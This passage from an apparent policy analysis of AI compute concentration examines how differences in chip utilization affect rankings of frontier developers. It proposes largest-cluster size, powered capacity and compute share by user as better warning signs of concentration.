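Companies commonly differ by up to about twofold in how well they use their chips, so the order of the top four is uncertain. If OpenAI used its chips half as well as the others, it would drop from first to fourth. To enter the top four, SpaceXAI would need a larger advantage in chip use than the evidence supports, and reports about its fleet suggest it is at a disadvantage.

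Correcting for utilization affects the overall picture of concentration less than it affects close comparisons. If SpaceXAI ran at 11 percent utilization and the other four developers at 40 percent, its share of the five companies' capacity would fall from 10 to 3 percent, but OpenAI's would rise only from 28 to 31 percent. A few companies would still have most of the compute. Claims about which of them leads, or about two countries whose totals are within a factor of two or three, need more care.

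### Figures that would serve better as warning signs

#### The largest single cluster

A company's largest cluster is the best simple guide to the biggest model it could train with standard methods. It is also one of the easier figures for outsiders to track because, as Pilz and colleagues explain, companies often announce their largest systems but have little reason to publish the size or number of smaller ones. Their data include 43 percent of the H100s Meta was reported to own but only about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for China. Chinese owners may avoid publicity for fear of American sanctions.

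The figure misses companies that train across several sites, which Pilz and colleagues say both Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done. If methods such as DiLoCo work at frontier scale, the more useful figure would be the total compute in sites large enough to hold a copy of the model.

#### Powered capacity

A count of chips that have power and cooling leaves out racks in warehouses, and outsiders can check it against satellite images and permits. The result still needs to be converted into operations per second, because comparing sites by megawatts alone overstates the capacity of those with inefficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does less than half as much arithmetic per watt as an Nvidia Blackwell rack, so two sites with the same power supply can differ more than twofold in computing speed.

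#### Compute by user

OpenAI, the largest user among the five frontier developers, had about 9 percent of all the compute sold by the end of 2025, or 11 to 15 percent of the compute that was running. A rise in that share over several quarters would be a clearer sign of concentration than a rise in the share of compute that a cloud company owns, because the user decides what the chips train.

Only the companies know these figures exactly. Epoch AI's estimates cover five developers, and a large lease can change them within a month, as Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 did. A user's total also combines compute for training, experiments and serving customers, so it is most useful alongside the size of the user's largest cluster. A developer whose share of use and largest cluster both grew faster than its rivals' would probably be gaining training capability, even if its MFU was average.
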